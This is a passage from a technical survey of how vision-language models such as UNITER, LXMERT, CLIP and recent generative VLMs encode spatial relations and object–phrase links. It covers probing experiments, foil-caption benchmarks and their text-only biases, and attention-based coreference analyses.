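The raw detector features, which serve as the baseline, already reach 36.38%, more than ten times chance. With the right caption, UNITER gains 20 points over this baseline by layer 11, about nine of them between layers 8 and 9. LXMERT gains nothing in its five image-only layers, then rises from 36.45% to 67.82% in layer 6, the first layer in which the boxes can attend to words.

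With an unrelated caption, UNITER's gain disappears, and its score stays within 1.4 points of the raw features at every layer. LXMERT falls to about 12%, far below the raw features. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, because LXMERT's boxes have to attend to the words even when the words are irrelevant, while UNITER's boxes can attend to other boxes instead. They do not say whether they retrained the probe for the unrelated captions. UNITER's flat scores suggest that they did, because a probe that had learned to rely on the right caption would probably do worse than the raw features when given a wrong one. If so, LXMERT's 12% means that the irrelevant text overwrote much of the information in its boxes.

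### Does the probe find the relation or the caption?

Cao and colleagues conclude that visual relations are "inherently registered" in both models. The leak described earlier is a simpler explanation that could also account for the results in the table, since the boxes would take up the relation word from the caption and the probe would recover it from them.

The way Visual Genome was built makes this plausible. According to *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, the relations come from region descriptions, of which crowd workers wrote an average of 42 per picture. For example, "man jumping over fire hydrant" yields the relation "jumping over" between the man and the hydrant. A picture's scene graph is the union of the graphs for its regions. Because the relation labels were taken from text, a caption that matches a relation usually contains the word for it. In Cao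 and colleagues' illustration of VALUE, the caption is "A white dog jumps up to catch a soccer ball" and the relation type is "catch".

They call UNITER's drop to the level of the detector features unsurprising because "no visual relation information can be obtained from the mismatched caption". Their comment supports this explanation, since a model that had worked out the relation from the picture would not need the caption. LXMERT's five image-only layers are a further test because no text reaches them, and they never beat the raw features by more than 0.23 points.

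On relation identification, LXMERT's score rises from about 75% to 87% in layer 6 with the right caption, but it unexpectedly also rises to 87% with an unrelated caption, which cannot reveal which two boxes belong together. Cao and colleagues do not explain this result or how they chose the pairs without a relation. If those pairs often included a box from the detector rather than from the annotators, the probe could score well by telling the two kinds of box apart. UNITER follows the expected pattern, scoring 86.35% at best with the right caption and 72.96% at the last layer with an unrelated one. Small gaps on this task mean little, because the two conditions differ by 1.7 to 2.5 points even in LXMERT's image-only layers, where the caption can have no effect.

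On balance, the caption explains most of the gain on classification. The models must still be able to carry the relation word from the text to the image tokens, but VALUE doesn't show whether the word reaches only the right pair of boxes or every box in the picture. It also doesn't include a caption that names both objects but omits the relation, such as "a dog and a ball". If UNITER beat the detector features with that caption, the relation would have to come from the picture.

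A more direct check would be to keep the photograph of the man in his hat, replace "wearing" with "holding" in the caption, and see whether the probe's prediction changes.

### Changing one word of the caption

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (October 2026), Garg and Shani developed a five-step test of this kind, but they applied it only to text.

1. They take a Visual Genome scene graph and turn its first five relations into a caption of up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table."
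2. They change one concept in the graph and write the caption again. Either a colour changes ("red" to "blue") or a spatial relation does ("on" to "beneath").
3. They run both captions through CLIP's text encoder and take the hidden state of the token that closes the caption.
4. They train a linear probe to predict the original word, using only original captions, from 80% of the pictures.
5. They test the probe on the edited captions of the other 20% and count how often it predicts the new word.

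The score, which they call EICS (evaluation-invariant concept stability), is that share minus chance:

EICS = Pr[probe(edited caption) = new word] − 1/C

where C is the number of possible words, 12 for colours and 16 for relations. A score of 0 means guessing, and the maximum is 0.917 for colours and 0.938 for relations. Because the nouns stay the same, a probe that has learned only that cups and tables go with "on" will keep answering "on" and fail. An ordinary probe test would have rewarded it.

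Garg and Shani compare CLIP with a bag-of-words baseline, the same probe trained on word counts. They averaged the results over five splits.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, closing token | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| CLIP, average of all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| CLIP, tokens of the edited word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Bag of words | 0.332 | 0.372 |

CLIP's hidden state at the closing token contains nearly as much information about colour as the word counts do, but less than a fifth as much about spatial relations. Without correcting for chance, the probe finds the new relation in about 13% of edited captions, against 43% for the word counts. Edits usually leave the probe's answer unchanged. On one split, this happened for 86% of relation edits and 51% of colour edits. Among 50 captions whose original relation the probe had identified correctly, it predicted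 the new relation for 4 after the edit and the original one for 35.

Reading the hidden states of the relation word's own tokens raises the score from 0.070 to 0.930, almost the maximum. This shows only that the hidden state of "beneath" still identifies the word "beneath", not that CLIP represents the relation. Garg and Shani interpret it the same way, since colour words also reach the maximum at their own position. The relation word can be identified there, but information about it mostly does not reach the summary vector that CLIP compares with the image.

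How much of that loss is specific to relations depends on caption length, because fitting five sentences into one vector will lose some detail. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the spatial score rose to 0.487, or 52% of the bag-of-words score, compared with 98% for colour. With short descriptions written by people, CLIP reached 31% of the bag-of-words score for relations and 97% for colour. The gap between colour and relations therefore remains, but the score of 0.070 exaggerates the loss for the short captions that CLIP usually processes. A more flexible probe scored only slightly higher at the last layer (0.086), and CLIP versions with wider text encoders scored no higher (0.053 and 0.045).

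A hidden state may also encode which relation word a caption contains without encoding which object is where. "A cup on a table" and "a table on a cup" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words probe cannot tell them apart. Garg and Shani wrote 1,280 single-sentence captions, swapped subject and object in each, and trained a probe to tell original from swapped. At CLIP's closing token, the probe was right 57.4% of the time (95% interval 53.5% to 61.0%), and 55.4% of the time when they left out relations that mean the same in both directions, such as "near". Even this may overstate what CLIP encodes about word order, since cups on tables are common and tables on cups are not, and the probe could be detecting how plausible the sentence is.

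The test edits only the caption, so it measures how the text encoder responds to a different description, not whether the image encoder represents the arrangement of objects. This also applies to LLaVA, the generative VLM in the study, which processed each caption with a blank grey picture. LLaVA's spatial score at the last input token was 0.115 and its colour score was only 0.143, so little information about either kind of word reaches that token. The prompt contained only the caption, with no question about colours or relations, so little in it required the model to carry that information forward.

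### Relations that no single patch contains

The text given to a generative VLM can name two objects without revealing their relation, as when a question asks which of two shapes an arrow points to. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used this in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* to study generated diagrams of five coloured shapes, each marked with a letter and joined by arrows. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL 8B for eleven properties. Some concern one shape, such as the colour of shape A, and others concern a pair, such as whether an arrow joins A and B and which way it points.

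They trained one probe per layer for the image patches and a separate probe for each word position in the question. Probes on single patches read the properties of one node better in deeper layers of the image encoder, and the best patches lay near that node. Accuracy on the properties of pairs stayed close to chance at every layer. These scores use the best patch at each layer, which can inflate them through luck, so the failure on pairs is more convincing. The failure also makes sense because a patch on node A can hold the letter and the colour, but the direction of the arrow depends on two nodes and the line between them.

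Probes on the image tokens alone found little evidence that the model encodes the arrows, but accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words in the question that name the target nodes. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the language model gathers information from the relevant patches once the text has specified which nodes matter. A linear probe could read an arrow's direction from hidden states inside the language model, even though the model's own answers about direction were right only 53.9% of the time, when guessing gets 50%.

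In pilot experiments, Yoshida and colleagues also found that the relation probe was nearly perfect on some patches because it output whatever colour the patch contained, without identifying the target. They therefore added an equal number of diagrams in which the target node or arrow did not exist, with "absent" as the correct label, so that the probe first had to detect whether the target was there.

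### SpatialProbe: four positions in 18 models

The broadest comparison of readout positions is SpatialProbe, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested 18 open-source VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters on simulated pictures of objects on a table. The questions cover position (left or right, near or far, above or below), orientation (which way an object or one of its parts faces) and geometry (whether two solids made of cubes fit together without rotating either one). They read the hidden states at the four positions described earlier and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training questions. The test objects did not appear in training.

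The scores below are averages over the models, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On a two-way question, a score of 84 means 92% correct.

| Property | Image vectors entering the language model | Image tokens at a later layer | Object's name in the question | Last input token | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.7 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 51 |
| Orientation | 48.6 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 15 |
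| Geometry | 19.4 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0 |

Which tokens a probe reads matters a great deal for geometry but hardly at all for position. Probes can read little about geometry from the image tokens, and almost none of it remains by the time the model reaches the object's name. What they can read is mostly whether one solid has been turned, and hardly anything about its shape. Probes with an extra hidden layer did no better.

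VALUE's caption problem doesn't arise here. The question names the objects and lists the options but does not give the answer, and the first column comes from the image encoder, before any text enters. So a probe can recover spatial relations from the hidden states of these models without help from a caption. How it does so needs care, though. For a relation between two objects, Yang and colleagues give the probe the difference between their hidden states. Suppose a direction u in the hidden state records how far to the right an object is. Then

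u · (h_A − h_B) = x_A − x_B

and the sign says whether A is to the right of B. The hidden states need to encode only where each object is, and the subtraction compares them. The scores in the first three columns therefore don't show that the model has worked out the relation itself. At the last input token there is only one vector, so by then the model must at least have brought information about the two objects together. That makes the 84.5 in that column stronger evidence than the 93.9 before it.

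Left and right may also be easy to read because an image encoder receives information about where each patch lies, so a probe might find them even in an encoder that had learned little. Yang and colleagues compare their probes with chance and with the model's answers, but do not report results for an untrained copy of the model. Their above/below questions give stronger evidence. In some pictures, the cube that appears higher in the image is not the one that is above the other in space. The models' answers were right 90.0% of the time when height in the image gave the correct answer and 34.8% when it didn't, while the probes were 81–96% accurate in both cases. The probes evidently picked up something closer to the cubes' actual arrangement than height in the image, the cue that the answers followed.

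Even when a probe can read a relation at every position, the position where it affects the answer also varies with the type of relation. When Yang and colleagues shifted an object's image tokens towards a different answer, the models gave that answer 37 percentage points more often on above/below questions than after a random shift. For left/right and near/far questions, the shift worked at the object's name instead of its image tokens, with increases of 14.8 and 24.4 points respectively.

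Yang and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states encode the new relation when the question describes a change, such as moving a cup 20 cm to the left, but the picture still shows the old one. To rule out probes that respond to the mere mention of a movement, they subtracted the rate at which the probe also gave the new relation when the question described moving a different object. The difference was 0.3 points at the image tokens, 12.2 at the object's name and 27.6 at the last input token. A relation the picture doesn't show therefore seems to form late, in the text part of the sequence, and a probe on the image tokens would miss it. For rotations there was hardly any update at any position, with at most 4.7 points at the last token.

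Yang and colleagues then had the models plan a simulated robot's actions. 17 of the 18 open models got movement actions right more often than rotation actions, which matches the probing results. When planning one action at a time, the open models succeeded in 9.4% of tasks on average, and the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded in 22.9%. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, succeeded in 54.2%, so the probing results come from models far weaker at this kind of task than the strongest one tested.

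## Testing relations with captions altered in one detail

A foil test checks whether a model can tell a true caption from one made false by a small change. It involves no training and uses only the model's output, so it avoids two problems with trained probes, which can pick up relations that never affect the output and can learn part of the task themselves. Researchers published several foil tests between 2021 and 2023, and most models did badly on them. Some of the results hold up, but others are hard to interpret because programs that never receive the picture can do as well as the models.

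### How to build and score a foil test

A foil has to be false of the photograph but otherwise as ordinary as the true caption, and the second condition takes more effort to meet. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2022) is a test with six parts, from counting to coreference, including one with 535 items on spatial relations. For these items, the researchers took captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs captioned by people, removed the preposition and had a language model fill the gap. A second program threw out ungrammatical results, and a third checked that the foil contradicted the caption. If the caption is "A mother scolds her son", then "encourages" makes a good foil, but "talks to" does not, because a mother who scolds her son is also talking to him. Three annotators then compared both sentences with the photograph, without knowing which was the original. An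 item stayed in the test if at least two of them judged that only the caption fit the photograph.

UNITER, LXMERT and CLIP already score how well an image and a caption match, so this test needs no trained probe and therefore no control tasks or selectivity measure. However, the result depends only on that score. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, object that the score comes from a summary of the whole input, which makes the effect of a single word hard to isolate, and that training contrasted true captions only with random ones.

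Let s(I, C) be the model's score for image I and caption C. Pairwise accuracy counts an item as correct if

s(I, caption) > s(I, foil)

Alignment accuracy counts the model as correct if it scores a true caption at least 0.5 or a foil below 0.5. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, prefer this stricter measure to pairwise comparison. In their example, a model that scores the true pair 0.91 and the false one 0.90 passes the pairwise comparison even though it has accepted a false description.

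A generative VLM has no matching score, so the experimenter can put both captions in the prompt and ask which one fits the image, or ask whether a single caption fits. The experimenter can also ask the yes/no question about each caption in turn and compare the model's probabilities of "yes".

The table shows one example of each main kind of edit. The first two are from VALSE and the third is from Winoground, a test described below.

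| Edit | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the relation | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table |
| Swap the two participants | A man shouts at a woman | A woman shouts at a man |
| Reorder the same words | The kid looks at them with the magnifying glass | The kid with the magnifying glass looks at them |

In the first example, the captions contain different words, so a model that ignores word order could still pass by associating "underneath" with how things under tables look. In the second, a model has to connect the shouting with the man, since both captions mention the same people and action. The third changes only what "with the magnifying glass" modifies. It also shows how hard it is to write a plainly false foil. All ten crowd workers who judged its second caption against the photograph of a child looking through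 the glass accepted it, because that child does have a magnifying glass.

### Verbs

SVO-Probes, a test by Hendricks and Nematzadeh, keeps the sentence fixed and changes the picture. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, the mismatched picture might show a girl sitting on grass. Other mismatches change the subject (a puppy lying on grass) or the object (a girl lying on a beach). The test covers 421 verbs and has over 48,000 image–sentence pairs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh used it to evaluate seven variants of an image-text transformer, including one close to ViLBERT, a two-stream model from 2019, and one close to UNITER.

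All seven models did worst on verbs. The ViLBERT-like model judged 73.4% of pairs correctly when the object was changed, 67.0% when the subject was changed and 60.8% when the verb was changed. These figures give true and mismatched pairs equal weight. On the verb items, the model accepted 93.8% of the true pairs but rejected only 27.8% of the mismatched ones. A much simpler baseline, which multiplied the detector's image features by BERT's text features, scored 66.3% on the whole test, against 64.3% for the ViLBERT-like model.

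Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspected the training data, which consisted of three million captions scraped from the web. Many of these only loosely describe their pictures, so a model trained on them may learn to accept loose descriptions as matches. When they trained the same model on COCO, a smaller set of hand-written captions, it rejected 55.5% of the pairs with a wrong verb, twice as many as before. But it also accepted fewer true pairs (75.2%), so part of the change came from the model rejecting more pairs in general.

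Beňová and colleagues reran the verb items on four models, and their results depend heavily on how accuracy is averaged. ViLBERT's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.2% when they blanked the whole image, because it then answered "no" to nearly everything and two thirds of the pairs are mismatched. If true and mismatched pairs count equally, as in the original study, ViLBERT scores about 58% with the image and 52% without it, so the image helps slightly, as expected.

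They also hid the verb in true captions and had the model fill it in. The right verb was among the model's top five guesses about 74% of the time, which they take as evidence that models understand verbs better than foil tests suggest. However, accuracy fell by only about 13% when they removed the whole image, so most of the successes came from the rest of the sentence.

### The same words in a different order

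Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, made it impossible to succeed by matching words alone. Each of the 400 items has two photographs and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four combinations. If caption C₀ belongs to image I₀ and C₁ to I₁, the three measures are:

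- Text score: the model picks the right caption for both images, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- Image score: the model picks the right image for both captions, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- Group score: all four inequalities hold.

Random scores pass the text test and the image test 25% of the time each. To pass the group test, both true pairings have to outscore both false ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 orderings of the four scores, or 16.67% of the time.

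| Winoground, per cent | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| UNITER-large | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA, matching head | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |

Thrush and colleagues tested twelve models from before 2022, some in several versions. None reached chance on the image or group score. Scores can fall below chance because a model that gives the same photograph the higher score for both captions gets an image score of zero, while random guessing gets 25%. Most models had a group score of zero on items whose two photographs came from the same photo series. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the image encoders could not distinguish such similar pictures, so the models scored one photograph higher regardless of the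 caption.

Some items test more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the test's items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical text. The test is also small, with only 400 items covering many linguistic phenomena. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) therefore introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has more than 50,000 items. Two of its four tasks test attributes and relations from Visual Genome, and the other two test word order. In the word-order tasks, the model has to pick the true caption from five, so guessing gets 20%. According to *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023), the four false captions are made by shuffling the nouns and adjectives, shuffling all the other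 words, shuffling groups of three words, and shuffling the words within each group. The models tested included CLIP, BLIP and FLAVA, and several scored at or below chance on some tasks.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this of contrastive models. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove that a text encoder can be optimal by CLIP's training objective and still give the same vector to a caption and to a version with two words swapped. They prove the same for replacing or adding a word. So training does not force CLIP to encode who does what to whom, although it doesn't prevent it either. The proof shows only that such an encoder exists, so experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces one.

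### Spatial relations and the response format

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tested spatial relations with their own photographs. Their benchmark, What'sUp, shows the same objects in different arrangements, for example a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it, so recognising the objects is not enough to find the answer. All 18 models they tested did poorly on this and two related sets of items. A version of BLIP that came close to human accuracy on VQA scored 56%. The researchers also found that LAION-2B, a widely used training collection, contains little reliable data on spatial relations. Neither giving more weight to captions with prepositions nor training on their own items solved the problem.

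On VALSE's spatial items, the response format strongly affects the score. The results for the first five models in the table come from the original study. Parcalabescu and Frank later tested the four generative models, which have 7 billion parameters each and were released between October 2023 and August 2024.

| VALSE spatial relations, per cent | Pairwise accuracy | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
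| CLIP | 64.3 | – |
| LXMERT | 60.2 | 50.8 |
| ViLBERT | 57.2 | 49.9 |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 (trained on twelve tasks) | 67.7 | 53.4 |
| VisualBERT | 39.7 | 49.3 |
| BakLLaVA | 84 | 50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 79 | 58 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 73 | 52 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 84 | 59 |

The generative models score 73–84% when they choose between the caption and the foil, but only 50–59% when they judge one caption at a time. Chance is 50% in both formats. When judging single captions, some models favour "yes" and others "no". LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna accepted 99% of the true captions but rejected only 4% of the foils, while BakLLaVA rejected every caption. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral leaned towards "no" and mPLUG-Owl3 towards "yes". Choosing between two captions hides this bias because the model has to pick one.

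Pairwise accuracy also measures something different in each half of the table. The older models score each caption separately, and the researcher compares the scores. The generative models receive both captions in one prompt, so they can compare the sentences and pick the one that sounds more likely. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this a likely reason for the gap. Results from text-only language models support their suspicion. GPT-1, a 2018 model that cannot process images, chose the true caption on 77.2% of the same items by picking the sentence to which it assigned the higher probability. Two of the four generative models scored about seven points higher than GPT-1, one scored about two points higher, and one scored lower.

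### Passing without the picture

The older image-text models did worse on VALSE's spatial items than the text-only GPT-1. On the items that swap the two participants, GPT-2, also text-only, scored 76.9% and the best image-text model 68.6%. Some of the swapped captions, such as "A ball throws a tennis player", are absurd enough to reject without the picture.

In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found exploitable biases in all the recent benchmarks of this kind that they examined. Text-only models did better on these benchmarks than the best VLMs of the time. Earlier benchmarks had made foils with fixed rules, so Hsieh and colleagues had large language models write fluent ones, then filtered the items to reduce what a text-only model could exploit. When they retested methods that were supposed to improve VLMs, most of the reported improvement disappeared, and they concluded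 that the earlier gains had been "hugely overestimated". SugarCrepe has 7,512 items, whose foils replace, swap or add a detail. The relation foils are all replacements, because swapping two relations usually produces nonsense.

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and found four kinds of bias:

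- Length: a foil that adds a detail is longer than the true caption.
- Plausibility: the foil describes something less likely, such as a park playing in a boy.
- COCO style: the true captions come from COCO, and a model that has learned how COCO captions sound can recognise them.
- Generated images: where a benchmark uses AI-generated pictures as the wrong answers, they look different from real photographs.

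To measure the first two, they gave only the captions to LLaMA2-13B, a language model, and computed each caption's log-probability:

log P(C) = Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Each extra token adds a negative log-probability, so the total favours short captions. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage and leaves a measure of plausibility. A captioning model was also trained and then used without images. The table compares these models with CLIP on part of SugarCrepe, where chance accuracy is 50%.

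| SugarCrepe foils, per cent correct | CLIP, with image | LLaMA, per token | LLaMA, total | Captioner without image, further trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an object | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Replace the relation | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Swap two objects | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average of all seven kinds | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

The 16.3% is as revealing as the 97.8%. Per token, LLaMA finds the foil more natural than the true caption in about 84% of the items that add an object, so a program that always chose the less natural sentence would be right about 84% of the time. On relations, the captioner without images beats CLIP by 12 points. VALSE's spatial items have the same weakness, since a captioner without images scores 83.1% on them and CLIP scores 64.3%.

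### What filtering can and cannot remove

Hsieh and colleagues had already filtered SugarCrepe with text-only models for grammar and common sense. The grammar model scores 52.7% on the result, close to chance, but the filtering left cues that other text-only models could use. Udandarao and colleagues got 67.8% and 68.5% from two close relatives of the grammar model and 79.5% from a larger language model, flan-t5-xl.

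Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, filtered their test, SCoDA, more thoroughly. Its captions combine two to twelve objects, attributes and relations from Visual Genome, and each foil replaces one of these details. They discarded foils that two language models rated much more or less likely than the true caption. Then they removed items step by step until three text-only models, which score common sense, grammar and word probability, each chose the true caption about half the time.

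Without this last step, a model could still often have picked the true caption from the text alone. Among captions made of objects and relations, the common-sense model had scored the true caption above a foil with a changed relation 66% of the time, and GPT-2 had done so 75% of the time. Getting all three models close to 50% meant discarding most of the data, which left only 31% of the items with objects and relations and 27% of those that also have attributes.

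A fourth text-only model might still find a cue that the three used for filtering missed, as happened with SugarCrepe. Visual Genome's annotations are also incomplete, so a substituted relation may be true of the picture, and text-only filtering can't detect this. Three people who judged a 1% sample of the items agreed with the intended answer about 94% of the time, so some items are probably wrong or unclear.

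The alternative is to design the test so that text alone cannot help. Udandarao and colleagues recommend matching several captions to several images at once, as Winoground's group score does. Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?*, had done something similar with the relation that VALUE's probes left in doubt. In one photograph, a man wears a hat and someone who is not a man wears glasses. The model has to prefer "A man is wearing a hat" to "A man is wearing glasses". A second photograph reverses the answer, and the model gets credit only if it is right on both. A model that ignores the pictures picks the same sentence both times and scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. In a check on 500 photographs, the human annotator made no mistakes.

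| Per cent of pairs correct | Whole photograph | Cropped to the person in question |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57 | 69 |
| UNITER | 54 | 64 |
| ViLT | 40 | 75 |
| ViLBERT | 28 | 66 |
| CLIP | 20 | 59 |

LXMERT and UNITER are well above chance here, although a model cannot tell from the captions who wears what. This is better evidence than VALUE's probes that the two models get some information about relations from the picture. In the second column, the photographs are cropped to remove the other person, so the model just has to recognise a man and a hat. UNITER gains only 10 points from cropping, which means that much of its shortfall comes from not recognising the objects. CLIP gains 39 points because it can often recognise the man, the hat and the glasses, but fails to connect the right ones when the photograph contains two people.

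Nikolaus and colleagues also tested versions of five models that other researchers had trained on the same three million web captions with the same objectives. All five, including UNITER and LXMERT, scored 20–27%. The original models' success therefore seems to depend more on their training data or extra training objectives than on their architecture.

### Scores in 2026

All the scores so far belong to models that are at least two years old. Gandhi and colleagues tested 15 open models, including four recent generative VLMs, on both SugarCrepe and SCoDA. They scored the generative models by asking whether the image shows what the caption describes and comparing the probability of "yes" for each caption. The SCoDA figures below are for captions made of objects and relations. "Single detail" is accuracy on short sentences that each contain one object or relation, such as "The sofa is in the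 living room". The gap is the share of that accuracy that disappears when the same detail sits in a full caption:

gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / accuracy on single details)

| Model | SugarCrepe, % | SCoDA, single detail, % | SCoDA, gap, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 68.9 | 3.64 |
| CE-CLIP (CLIP trained further on foils) | 87.0 | 71.9 | 4.97 |
| BLIP | 92.9 | 80.2 | 2.11 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 85.8 | 0.92 |
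| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9 | 88.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94.3 | 89.8 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.4 | −0.34 |

Open models now get about 94% on SugarCrepe, so the test barely distinguishes them. BLIP, a model from 2022, scores higher than Gemma3-12B on SugarCrepe but more than five points lower on SCoDA. The best open models reach almost 90% on objects and relations in SCoDA, about four points below the human annotators, and lose little or nothing when the detail is part of a full caption. The early finding that VLMs can barely tell one relation from another no longer holds for these models, at least when they only have to rank a true caption above a foil.

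These figures have three limitations. Ranking two captions is easier than judging one alone, and Gandhi and colleagues did not report how often the models wrongly accept a foil on its own. The SCoDA columns also mix foils that change an object with foils that change a relation, and relations are usually harder. Finally, scores for the same model differ between studies. CLIP gets 81.0% on SugarCrepe here and 72.9% in Udandarao and colleagues' audit, so a gain of a few points between two papers may come from the scoring method.

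A higher benchmark score can mislead. Of the six methods for improving CLIP that Gandhi and colleagues compared, CE-CLIP raised the SugarCrepe score most, by about six points. It also recognised single details better than the original CLIP, but lost more of that ability in full captions.

Longer captions remain a problem in a harder version of the test, where the model must pick the true caption from five. Accuracy on a changed detail falls mainly as the caption gains more details of the same kind. For example, objects become harder to check when the caption adds a second object, but an extra attribute has little effect. For relations, this pattern is clear in most contrastive models and weaker in the generative ones. In the contrastive models' text encoders, adding details of the same kind also moves the vectors of the true caption and its foil closer together. That fits the layer-by-layer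 results for CLIP, in which a spatial word faded from the summary vector as the caption grew longer.

Gandhi and colleagues tested no closed commercial model, and the largest generative model they tested has 12 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often as the best open model on SpatialProbe's planning tasks, so the strongest systems probably do better on foils too.

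## Testing whether a phrase is linked to the right object

To judge the caption "a man is wearing a hat" against a photograph of two people, a model has to connect "a man" with the right person. CLIP often failed at this in the hat-and-glasses test by Nikolaus and colleagues, even though it could recognise the objects. Other researchers have tested this connection on its own, usually calling it coreference, the linguistic term for two expressions referring to the same thing. Their results range from barely above chance to almost 90%, partly because researchers use the term for three different tasks.

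### Three tasks that share a name

Cao and colleagues use "visual coreference" to mean the link between a noun phrase and an image region, such as "a hat" and the box around it.

VALSE, by Parcalabescu and colleagues, tests coreference with short texts like "A woman is driving a motorcycle. Is she wearing a helmet?" To answer, a model has to link "she" to the woman in the previous sentence and find her in the photograph.

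In entity matching, the same objects appear in a picture and in a written list, and the model has to work out which entry describes which object. *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities* (Alonso, Azkune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has a camera image of the traffic and a separate list of nearby vehicles with their speeds. Because the speeds are only in the list, the car's software has to match each entry to a vehicle in the image.

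### Attention between boxes and phrases in VALUE

VALUE's test uses Flickr30k Entities, in which each link between a phrase and a box has one of eight types, such as people, clothing or animals. Cao and colleagues first looked for heads in UNITER that let boxes take in information from words. A head counted for a given picture and caption if at least one box v gave more than half its attention to the text:

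Σₜ α(v, t) > 0.5 for some box v, where t runs over the words

One head met this condition in 92% of examples, but only 15% of the 144 heads met it in more than half of them. The condition is lenient because one box out of 36 or more is enough, and it doesn't require that box to attend to the right word.

They then measured each head's attention weight from a box to the phrase that describes it, taking the highest weight among the phrase's words. For each type, they report the head with the highest average. As a control, they repeated the search with a random noun phrase in place of the right one. They also measured the opposite direction, from phrase to box, with a random box as the control.

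| UNITER, average weight in the best head | Box to its phrase | Box to a random phrase | Phrase to its box | Phrase to a random box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Vehicles | 0.194 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Scene | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
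| Body parts | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.038 |

A box around an animal gives the phrase that names it about twice as much weight as a random phrase. For body parts the ratio is only 1.3. Weights from phrases to boxes are much lower, and a phrase about clothing gives its own box no more weight than a random box. LXMERT shows the same pattern for people. The weight from box to phrase is 0.145 for matching pairs and 0.056 for random ones, while the weight from phrase to box is 0.063 for matching pairs and 0.057 for random ones.

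Cao and colleagues take the low weights from phrases to boxes as indirect evidence that the text takes in little visual information. But they added the detector's boxes to the annotated ones, so a single dog may have several overlapping boxes, and the weights may be low simply because attention from the word "dog" is spread across them. In the other direction, each box can concentrate on one phrase, because the caption usually names the dog only once. Adding up the weights on all the boxes that cover the dog would test this explanation.

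They conclude that a few heads specialise in coreference. Head 12 of layer 9, for example, has the highest weight from box to phrase for four of the seven types in the table. But it also has the highest weight on random phrases for all seven. In this head, boxes seem to attend to noun phrases in general, with some preference for the right one.

An average also doesn't show how often the head picks out the right pair, which Cao and colleagues report in an appendix. The best head for each type gave the linked pair a higher weight than any other pair for 59% of instruments and 53% of animals, but only 37% of clothing, 33% of people, 28% of scenes and 23% of body parts.

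### Detecting a link and naming its type

Some links might be detectable only from several heads together, so Cao and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of a box and a phrase. They used the same two kinds of probe as for relations between boxes. One takes the attention weights of all heads as input, and the other multiplies two hidden states from the same layer. For a phrase of several words, the first probe uses the highest attention weight among the words, and the second uses the average of their hidden states.

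Each probe was trained on two tasks. In detection, the probe predicts whether a phrase and a box belong together. In classification, it predicts which of the eight types a link belongs to. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The layers listed for LXMERT are its five cross-modal layers.

| Probe input | Detection, UNITER | Detection, LXMERT | Classification, UNITER | Classification, LXMERT |
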